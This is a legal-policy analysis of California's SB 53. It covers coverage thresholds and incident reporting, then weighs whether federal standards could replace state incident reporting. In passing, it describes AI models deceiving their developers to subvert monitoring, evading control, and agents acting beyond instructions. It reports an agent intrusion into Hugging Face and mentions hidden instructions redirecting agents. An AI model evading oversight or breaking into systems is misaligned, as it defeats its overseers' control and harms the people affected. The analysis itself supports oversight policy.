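# Federal deference and definition updates in California's SB 53

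## What SB 53 requires and which agencies run it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Companies that train such models must publish information about them, and the largest companies must also explain how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. All must report certain serious incidents to the authorities. SB 53 was the first US state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

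State senator Scott Wiener first tried a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have created new liability for harms from AI and required developers to build in a way to shut their models down (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then convened a group of experts whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The new law's reasoning is that companies should design and disclose their own safety practices because they hold most of the technical knowledge, while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes this approach and notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

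SB 53 has two clauses meant to help the law keep up with AI, which develops faster than legislatures usually amend statutes. The first lets the Office of Emergency Services (OES) accept compliance with a federal standard in place of California's rules on incident reporting. This clause covers only incident reporting, so a company that uses it must still publish its safety framework and disclose its assessments of catastrophic risk. The second requires the California Department of Technology (CDT) to review three definitions every year and advise the Legislature on changing them.

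### Who the law covers

Coverage depends on definitions in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. These start with the foundation model, which *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the enacted text archived by AGORA, defines as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. For example, if a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model is a frontier model because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

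A *frontier developer* is a person, which in law includes a company, who has trained a frontier model or started training one. A developer that has started a training run and intends to use more than 10^26 operations qualifies before the model is finished.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are persons that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. A frontier developer with little revenue of its own therefore falls in this category if its parent company's revenues bring the combined total above $500 million. An independent start-up may train an equally powerful model and stay outside the category until its own revenues are high enough. Because the test uses the preceding calendar year's revenues, a company can enter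 or leave the category in January without training a new model.

One more term runs through nearly every duty. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
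- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Both parts of the definition must be met. A $2 billion accounting fraud committed with a model's help under close human direction does not qualify. A fall in a company's share price does not qualify either, because the statute excludes lost equity value from property damage.

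### Publishing and assessing: section 22757.12

The first group of duties concerns what a model might do. These duties recur whether or not anything has gone wrong, and most apply to large frontier developers.

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses to identify danger, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and its response to critical safety incidents. California prescribes no particular test or safety level for any of these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before passage, accordingly calls the bill "very light-touch". But a company that doesn't follow its own framework violates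 the law. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far third-party evaluators took part, and describe the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model.

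Deployment here means making a model available to a third party, other than mainly to develop or evaluate it. A model used only by the company's own staff triggers no transparency report, even if it is the company's most capable model. Instead, a large frontier developer must send OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and communicates to OES in writing. Earlier versions of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement late in the process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

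The section also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

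### Reporting incidents: section 22757.13

The second group of duties begins with an event. Here the size of the company makes no difference: every frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* involving one of its frontier models. There are four kinds:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and whoever copies them has in effect copied the model.
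2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it happens in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

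The first three kinds require actual harm. A thief who copies a model's weights and injures nobody has not caused a reportable incident. On the natural reading of the second kind, a model that carries out a cyberattack on its own and does $300 million of damage has not caused one either, unless it also deceived its developer in the way the fourth kind describes. Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a high bar that spares companies work but may also leave governments with less information for preventing later harms. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, a 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the bar.

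A developer ordinarily has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. The report includes the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report.

If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This may be a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be OES. Published guides to the law are often unclear about this. Singer and Phillips-Robins, for example, say urgent notices go to OES. They also say that only large developers must report incidents, but the statute requires all frontier developers to do so. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, and it is not obvious whether a developer that has warned the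 police must still file with OES, though doing so is the cautious course.

In a year with no critical safety incidents, a large frontier developer would have no incident reports to file. It would still have to keep its framework current, publish a transparency report for each new frontier model it deployed, and send OES about four internal-use summaries on the default schedule.

### Agencies and penalties

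OES, the state's emergency-management agency, receives the confidential filings. Its online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, takes critical safety incident reports and internal-use summaries as separate submissions. The public can also report incidents there. OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are both exempt from the state's public records law, but OES must give the public an anonymized, aggregated account of incidents every year from January 1, 2027.

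The California Department of Technology (CDT), which also oversees the state's information technology projects, reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer each year. It does not handle incidents. For the first review, it accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, through a form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

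CDT can only recommend updates to the definition of a covered developer, and any update needs a vote of the Legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with CDT's advisory reports. Broader reforms also need a legislative vote. In September 2026, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* directed state agencies to propose amendments, including a wider definition of critical safety incidents. The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, are not yet law.

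Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and depends on the violation's severity. A developer can be penalized for not publishing or sending a required document, making a forbidden false statement, not reporting an incident, or not following its own framework. Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore just under 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can incur it.

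The penalty section, 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that section. The act's whistleblower rules still bar it from retaliating against safety staff who report violations to the Attorney General.

SB 53 also leaves other state law in place, so the Attorney General can sue without relying on it. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 15, 2026, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit.

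### Where the two adaptive clauses sit

| Clause | Who acts | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal standards, section 22757.13(h)–(j) | OES, by regulation | Which rules a developer may follow to satisfy the incident-reporting section | Frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries under section 22757.12 |
| Definitions, section 22757.14 | CDT recommends, the Legislature decides | Which models and developers the law covers | The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, which CDT's review does not include |

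Under the federal clause, a developer that meets a federal standard designated by OES is deemed to comply with "this section", which means only section 22757.13. The duty to send OES internal-use summaries is in section 22757.12(d), so a large frontier developer that switched to a federal standard for its incident reports would still have to send California those summaries. This duty is the easiest to place in the wrong section, because the summaries go to OES through the same portal as incident reports and the Legislature directed OES to set up a channel for them in section 22757.13.

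## How compliance with a federal rule can replace California incident reporting

Under subdivisions (h), (i) and (j) of section 22757.13, a frontier developer can satisfy California's incident-reporting rules by meeting a federal standard that OES has approved. As of early December 2026, OES does not appear to have approved any standard, so every frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents under California's rules.

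### How a developer switches to a federal standard

The process starts with OES, which may adopt regulations designating one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as *designated federal standards*. Each standard must have rules for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The standard does not need to require any report to California.

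The developer then declares to OES that it intends to comply by meeting the designated standard. If a company already reports incidents to a federal agency, those reports do not count in California until it makes this declaration. The enacted text, archived by AGORA, specifies no form or waiting period for the declaration and does not include it in the list of records exempt from public disclosure. The public may therefore be able to learn which companies have opted in, even though it cannot read their incident reports.

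After the declaration, California treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. This *deemed compliance* covers the 15-day report to OES and the 24-hour warning about imminent danger, because both duties are in that section. But a developer that opts in and then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53.

A developer can end deemed compliance at any time by withdrawing its declaration and returning to California's rules. OES can also end it by revoking the designation, which it must do if the standard no longer meets the two conditions.

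OES has much more freedom in designating a federal standard than in keeping one. It "may" designate a standard, so no company can force it to approve one, however strict. A court could probably order OES to revoke a designation if the standard had clearly become too weak, because the law uses "shall" for revocation, though judges might defer to OES where equivalence was debatable. The law sets no deadline for revocation and no schedule for rechecking designated standards.

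It is less clear whether OES could end a designation that still meets both conditions, for instance because it finds that it needs the reports itself. An agency can usually repeal a regulation that it was free not to adopt. However, under subdivision (i), a revocation ends deemed compliance only if it is made because the conditions are no longer met.

Federal guidance is ordinarily voluntary, but a developer that opts in to guidance designated by OES must follow it under California law. Suppose a federal agency recommends that developers report serious incidents to it within 72 hours, and OES designates the recommendation. A developer that has not opted in can ignore it and follow California's 15-day rule. If a developer opts in and reports after 100 hours, it has violated California law, even though it has broken no federal rule and would have been well within the state's usual deadline.

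### No designation so far

When Newsom signed SB 53, OES had little to designate. In its announcement, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) criticized the federal government for failing to enact comprehensive AI policy and presented the new law as filling the gap. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, published more than a year later on November 10, 2026, described the federal government as still working through similar questions. Its summary discusses several choices California faces in carrying out SB 53, such as which companies to cover and how to triage incident information, but mentions no designated federal standard.

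If Congress or a federal agency adopted a suitable standard, the switch would still take time. California's ordinary rulemaking requires public notice, at least 45 days for written comments, and review by the state's Office of Administrative Law. Until OES finishes that process, a developer's declaration has no effect, because there is no designated standard to meet.

### Four hard cases

The wording of these subdivisions leaves several questions open. Suppose OES has designated a federal rule that requires developers to report a critical safety incident to a federal agency within 10 days and to send an analysis of its causes within 60 days. The rule otherwise matches California's.

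#### The developer meets only part of the standard

If a large frontier developer reports an incident to the federal agency on day 8 but never sends the analysis the federal standard requires, the words "to the extent" suggest that its report satisfies California's 15-day rule. But the developer has still failed to meet the federal standard, which violates SB 53 even though California's own rules require no analysis. Opting in to a stricter federal standard therefore adds to a developer's duties under state law.

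It is less clear whether the company would have to pay a penalty. The penalty section lists the violations it covers, and the list does not include failing to meet a designated federal standard. The list does cover missing required documents, so the Attorney General could argue that the analysis was one. The company could answer that only the federal rule required the analysis.

If the developer hides the incident altogether, it is not deemed compliant, because it made no report. It has therefore also broken the ordinary duty to report to OES, and the penalty applies.

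In a third case, the developer misses the federal deadline but reports to OES on day 12. It has done everything California requires of companies that have not opted in, but it has still violated SB 53 because it had declared that it would follow the federal standard. Withdrawing the declaration on day 13 would change its duties from then on, but nothing in the text suggests that it would erase the earlier violation.

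#### The federal standard becomes weaker after designation

Suppose the federal agency extends its reporting deadline from 10 days to 60. The federal rule is now weaker than California's 15-day rule, so OES must revoke the designation. Before OES does so, a developer that has opted in discovers an incident and reports it to the federal agency 40 days later.

The developer's position depends on which version of the federal rule counts as the designated standard. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the California Supreme Court explained that a statute referring to a specific law ordinarily adopts that law without later amendments, while a reference to a general body of law ordinarily includes later changes. State rules on regulations also favor a fixed version, because an agency that incorporates a document by reference must generally identify it by title and date. If OES had named the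 federal rule specifically, the 10-day version would probably still apply, and the report on day 40 would be late.

The developer could reasonably reply that deemed compliance lasts until OES revokes the designation, which the Legislature requires it to do when a standard no longer qualifies. That duty would have little use if a designation always froze the federal text at its original strength, though it would still matter if California tightened its own rules. For example, if the Legislature adopted Newsom's proposal to widen the definition of critical safety incident, a designated standard could stop being equivalent even if its text stayed the same.

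OES could prevent most of this dispute when it writes the regulation. It could designate a dated version of the federal rule and state that the designation lapses if the agency amends the rule. Without that provision, a cautious developer would keep to the original 10-day deadline, or withdraw its declaration and report to OES.

#### A smaller frontier developer opts in and fails

If a frontier developer with annual revenue of $40 million and no affiliates opts to comply with the federal rule and then conceals an incident from the federal agency, it violates SB 53 but faces no civil penalty under the act. The same is true of any smaller developer that conceals an incident from OES, so this gap exists with or without the federal option.

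The violation could still have other consequences. If the designated standard is a binding federal law, it may carry its own penalties, but guidance would not. Safety staff can still report the violation to the Attorney General, who could try suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. The company would presumably argue that the Legislature deliberately spared small developers from penalties.

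#### A company stops sending its risk-assessment summaries

A large frontier developer that meets the federal standard in full might decide that it no longer has to send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to OES. Its best argument would be that section 22757.13 mentions these summaries, and California treats the developer as complying with that section.

The argument fails because that passage only tells OES to set up a channel. The duty to send the summaries is in section 22757.12, which deemed compliance does not cover. The conditions for designation support this reading. OES compares a federal standard only with California's incident reporting rules, so a standard could qualify without requiring any risk assessments. If deemed compliance also excused the summaries, companies could stop sending them without providing a substitute.

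Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a legal guide to the act, likewise treats incident reports and internal-use summaries as separate duties. A company that skips a summary has failed to send a required document, so on the default quarterly schedule, a year without summaries could mean four violations and penalties of up to $4 million. The company must also keep publishing its framework and transparency reports, because those duties are separate from incident reporting too.

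### Where the federal option came from

Legislators added the federal option late. The version of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on July 16, 2025 would have had developers report incidents to the Attorney General. Section 22757.13 ended at subdivision (g) and offered no federal alternative, even with the committee's proposed amendments. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists further amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5. By September 5, legislators had moved incident reporting to OES and added the three subdivisions.

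The legislative analyses of SB 53 contain little explanation of the option to comply with a federal rule in place of California incident reporting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed it in a few sentences of its analysis for a September 11 hearing, suggesting that it "may lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting". The Assembly floor analysis lists 13 recent changes to the bill but not this one, although its cost estimate allows for OES to adopt regulations "if warranted". The Senate floor analysis, written for the Senate's final vote, omits the option from its summary of the bill.

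It is not known who proposed the clause. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the late changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener also held talks with TechNet, a technology trade group. Wiener's office told the newspaper it could not say who had made individual edits or why.

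OpenAI had publicly asked for something similar a few weeks earlier, in an August 11, 2025 letter to Newsom from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it has signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for national-security risks. The letter does not name SB 53, and its proposal differs from the enacted clause in important ways.

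| | OpenAI's request | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| California duties replaced | State requirements for frontier developers in general | Incident reporting only |
| Outside rules accepted | The EU code or an agreement with a federal agency | Federal laws, regulations or guidance that OES has designated |
| What the developer must do | Sign the code or the agreement | Declare its intent and meet the standard |
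| Required strength | A "parallel" framework | Substantially equivalent or stricter |

Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could have met California's requirements by signing an agreement, including any state rules on safety frameworks and risk assessments. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds called the proposal an attempt at regulatory arbitrage, meaning that companies would choose the rules that suited them best. The enacted clause leaves less room for this because a company cannot opt in to a standard substantially weaker than California's.

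When he signed the bill, Newsom wrote that if the federal government adopted national standards at least as protective as SB 53, California would need to align its rules so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He said SB 53 met this obligation through a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting (Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*). He also encouraged the Legislature to watch for federal standards and, if necessary, align state law with them while keeping SB 53's high bar. His message supports a narrow reading of the clause, in which federal standards can replace only the incident reporting duty unless the Legislature changes the law.

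The timing makes it possible that OpenAI's letter influenced the clause. Lehane had also used the phrase "compliance pathway", and Newsom's office took part in the discussions that produced the September amendments. But the phrase is common in regulation, and none of these documents shows that the letter led to the clause. Newsom's message came after the Legislature had passed the bill, so it is evidence of how he understood the clause but not of who wanted it.

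### The case for accepting federal reports

The argument for deference to a federal standard has three premises:

1. A second report on the same incident costs a company effort and adds little safety.
2. The federal government is better placed than a state to deal with dangerous AI incidents.
3. The public remains equally protected, because OES can designate only an equivalent or stricter standard.

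If all three are true, California loses nothing by accepting the federal report and companies save some work.

Complaints about duplication were common while the Legislature considered the bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were warning Wiener's office about needless paperwork and a patchwork of state laws. Incident reporting, however, requires little paperwork. California asks for only a few basic facts, and the threshold for a critical safety incident is high enough that most companies will rarely have to file a report.

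The complaint is stronger when it concerns timing. A company files these reports while it is still trying to understand and contain an incident, and trade groups told legislators that it may not know all the facts within 15 days. Meeting different deadlines for several agencies could also divert staff who are needed elsewhere. But California can remove only its own deadline. As CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, New York and Illinois have comparable frontier AI laws, and a developer that opts in under SB 53 must still follow those laws.

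Lehane argued that national bodies can carry out safety reviews and tests that a state cannot, because some require sensitive information and national-security knowledge. This is plausible for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, but less relevant to receiving an incident report, which takes no special access. It is also no reason for California to stop receiving reports, because OES can already pass them to the federal government. OES is also acquiring some expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there.

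OpenAI has since become more favorable to state rules. In August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve their cybersecurity throughout development.

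OpenAI also wants national rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* describes the company's approach as "reverse federalism", in which states build a baseline that Congress later writes into federal law. If Congress did this without displacing state law, OES could have a federal standard that closely resembled California's own.

### What California could lose

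The main objection to deference is that an equally strict federal rule may not protect California equally well. OES compares the strictness of the two sets of reporting rules, but the Legislature expressly allowed it to designate a federal standard under which California receives no reports. Companies could then report the same incidents by the same deadlines, but only to the federal government, which could leave OES with less information than before.

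The loss would show up in OES's annual report, which covers only incidents that OES has reviewed. Suppose frontier developers have six critical safety incidents in a year, and the developers responsible for five of them have opted in to a standard under which California receives no reports. OES might review only one incident. The Legislature could then conclude from OES's report that incidents were rare, when companies had merely reported them elsewhere. OES might also have to leave out most of the details, since it is hard to anonymize a summary of one event. The public has few other sources, because incident reports are confidential. CalMatters (2025) noted that SB 53's transparency measures do not give the public full visibility.

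Enforcement could also become harder. A company that opts in and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law, but the Attorney General has to discover the failure before acting on it. If the federal agency keeps the reports it receives confidential, state lawyers may be unable to tell whether a company reported an incident at all, or whether its report was late or incomplete.

Supporters of deference can point to other sources of information that would help the state, but these are a poor substitute for incident reports from developers. OES would still receive internal-use summaries and reports from the public, and employees could still go to the Attorney General. But OES does not have to review the public's reports, and outsiders may never learn of an incident inside a company. The expert report behind SB 53 recommended voluntary reports from users to supplement mandatory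 reports from developers, not to replace them.

Supporters can also point out that the Legislature said it wanted companies to report incidents promptly to "the government", without specifying which one. A federal agency that receives reports from every developer in the country would see patterns that California could miss. A stricter federal standard might also cover incidents that SB 53 leaves out, such as the theft of a model's weights when nobody is hurt. Public authorities as a whole would then have more information, even if less of it reached OES.

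The best reply is that OES does not have to designate any federal standard. It can wait until a federal agency agrees to share its reports, or favor a standard under which developers send a copy to California. Either approach would spare companies a second set of rules and still let OES see the incidents. But SB 53 does not require OES to secure access to the reports. OES could lawfully designate a standard without that access, and the state could then lose much of the evidence that the reporting rules were meant to produce.

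## Which federal standards could count as substantially equivalent

OES can wait for a federal standard that suits California, but the law limits which standards it may accept. No federal instrument that existed in early December 2026 clearly qualifies. The closest is a set of voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October, but they don't cover some incidents that California requires developers to report.

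### What the two conditions test

The first condition is that a federal document must impose or state rules for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in section 22757.13. The document must cover much the same four kinds of event, but it doesn't have to use California's term for them. The act does not define "substantially equivalent".

The second condition is that the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. This rules out some strict reporting rules that have nothing to do with AI. For example, federal workplace-safety regulations give employers eight hours to report an employee's death on the job. If a frontier model killed a laboratory worker, the employer would have to report the death long before California's 15-day deadline. But those regulations are intended for ordinary workplace safety,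 so OES could not designate them.

It is unclear whether a federal document must cover all three routes to catastrophe in SB 53's definition. A document that covers only loss of control would probably qualify, since any one route is enough to make a risk catastrophic under the act.

### Breaking equivalence into parts

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sorts reporting systems by seven dimensions, including who sends and receives reports, what type of incident counts, how far the risk has materialized, and how reporting is enforced. A workable comparison of a federal standard with SB 53 would cover who must report, which events they must report, how quickly, what the report must contain, who receives it, and whether anyone can enforce the duty.

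Who receives the report and whether the federal standard is mandatory matter much less under the act, because the recipient can be a federal agency and even voluntary guidance binds developers that opt in. The contents of the report are also easy to match, because California requires so little. Most disputes would therefore be about who reports, which events count and how fast the report must arrive. SB 53 does not say how to weigh these factors.

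Suppose a federal rule requires every frontier developer to report within 72 hours, but only if a model has caused death or injury. In one year there are five critical safety incidents, two of which injure people. In the other three, nobody is hurt, but a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report all five incidents within 15 days under California's rule, but only the two that injured people, within 72 hours, under the federal rule.

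OES could judge the federal rule as a whole and decide that its speed makes up for the missing events. The wording allows this, because it compares one set of "standards or requirements" with another. OES could instead require rough equivalence on each part, in which case the federal rule fails.

The second approach fits the act better. The Legislature wrote that incident reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that a developer must report before anyone has been harmed. Getting injury reports 12 days sooner does not replace those early warnings about deception. The word "substantially" gives OES some discretion. A federal rule that covered all four kinds of incident and allowed 20 days instead of 15 might qualify, provided it kept something like the 24-hour warning for imminent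 danger.

A narrow rule could also end reporting of incidents it doesn't cover. If a developer that has opted in reports both injuries on time, it has met the federal standard in full and could argue that it doesn't have to report the deception to anyone. California could answer that deemed compliance extends only to events the federal rule covers. The text does not settle this, so OES would take a real risk if it designated a narrow rule without addressing the question in the regulation.

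### The federal candidates in December 2026

Four federal instruments come closest to incident reporting for frontier AI. The first is the pending rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. The second is the testing agreements between AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The third is the October guidance, and the fourth is a White House demand that AI companies disclose incidents. Neither OES nor a court appears to have ruled on any of them, so the conclusions in the table are analysis.

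| California's rule | CIRCIA rule | CAISI agreements | October guidance | White House demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports: every frontier developer | Critical infrastructure operators; final scope not public | Companies that signed | Organizations training or evaluating highly capable AI agents | All AI companies |
| Events: four kinds of critical safety incident | Cyber incidents and ransom payments | None announced | AI control incidents and near-misses | Incidents involving their models |
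| Speed: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | None announced | No binding deadline | Immediately |
| Contents: date, reasons it qualifies, description, internal use | Final version not public | No incident report announced | Recommends root-cause analysis and after-action reports | Left to a process that officials are to design |
| Recipient: OES, though a federal agency would do | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | CAISI and other federal evaluators | Three federal agencies | Federal officials |
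| Enforcement: civil penalties for large frontier developers | Subpoenas and court action | Voluntary | Voluntary | No penalties specified |
| Equivalent reporting? | No: wrong events | No: no reporting duty announced | Probably not: some events missing | Not yet: too little detail |
| Aimed at catastrophic risk? | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Arguably |

#### The cyber-incident rule

The CIRCIA rule has the firmest deadlines of the four, but it is not yet in force. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed it in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. CIRCIA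 is already federal law, but companies won't have to report until the rule takes effect.

Companies will have 72 hours to report a cyber incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, much shorter than California's 15 days. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment, whereas California's 24-hour deadline applies to imminent danger.

It is not certain which AI companies the rule will cover. It applies to operators in 16 critical infrastructure sectors (Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026)), including information technology (Crowell's *DHS Announces Virtual Town Halls on CIRCIA Final Rule*). The 2024 proposal would have covered companies in these sectors that exceed federal small-business limits, plus some smaller ones. It would probably have included a large AI company, but might not have included a start-up training a frontier model. According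 to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), the text of the final rule is not public, and it is unclear how much CISA changed the proposal.

Whatever its final text says about coverage, the CIRCIA rule is about attacks on information systems, while most of the events SB 53 covers involve harm done by an AI model. The two laws also put the duty to report on different parties. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, CIRCIA would have put that duty on Hugging Face, as the victim, if it had applied. SB 53 puts its duty on the developer. A model that secretly disabled its developer's monitoring might not cause a reportable cyber incident under CIRCIA.

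The rule is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it could require a covered developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. But OES could not designate the rule on that basis, because it would still not cover most critical safety incidents.

CIRCIA also bars a state from regulating a company using information the state obtained solely through that company's report to CISA, unless the state expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. A designation by OES would arguably count as that permission. If so, California could use the reports in enforcement, but it would still have to get them from CISA.

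#### CAISI's agreements with AI companies

In a 2025 letter, Lehane asked California to accept safety agreements with CAISI as compliance. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. CAISI had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

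The agreements let the government test models before release and study them afterward. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so evaluators can see what a model can do. This work is clearly meant to assess serious risks, so it probably meets the purpose condition.

But the agreements are also not laws or regulations, and they are hard to call guidance documents, since they bind only those who sign them. CAISI's announcement describes testing, research and information-sharing, but mentions no duty to report incidents. NIST's slides from a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from an incident report, a formal notice to a designated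 authority about a qualifying event.

The agreements have more in common with the assessments of catastrophic risk under section 22757.12, which the federal option does not replace.

#### The October guidance

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), is a stronger candidate from CAISI. The center helped write it under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, and the ninth is to notify the government. OES may designate a guidance document of this kind. The document probably meets the purpose condition too, because it aims to help companies prevent and respond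 to incidents in which AI systems do not act as intended or authorized.

The guidance focuses on *control incidents*, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. It is broader than SB 53 in some ways, because a control incident need not harm anyone outside the company and the guidance also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. The guidance could cover an event like the Hugging Face breach, which fell below California's threshold, since it gives an agent's unauthorized intrusion into another organization's systems as an example of what can happen during a control incident.

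The guidance is narrower than SB 53 where a human is behind the harm. If someone steals a model's weights and the theft leads to a death, California requires a report, but the guidance does not count the theft as a control incident because no agent acted without instructions. Nor does it count a terrorist's use of a model to build a biological weapon if the model only follows instructions. The guidance even excludes cases where an agent crosses its limits because an outsider hid instructions in the material it was reading.

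The guidance therefore probably fails the reporting condition, even if companies notify the government very quickly. OES can designate more than one federal document, so it might try to fill the gap by adding the CIRCIA rule, which could cover the stolen weights. But the act seems to require each document to qualify by itself, and the two together would still leave out the biological weapon.

It would also be hard to tell when a company had broken the guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and say that some practices may depend on severity. They list an incident scoring system as future work. A developer that opted in would therefore help decide what it had to do to comply.

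#### The White House demand and other documents

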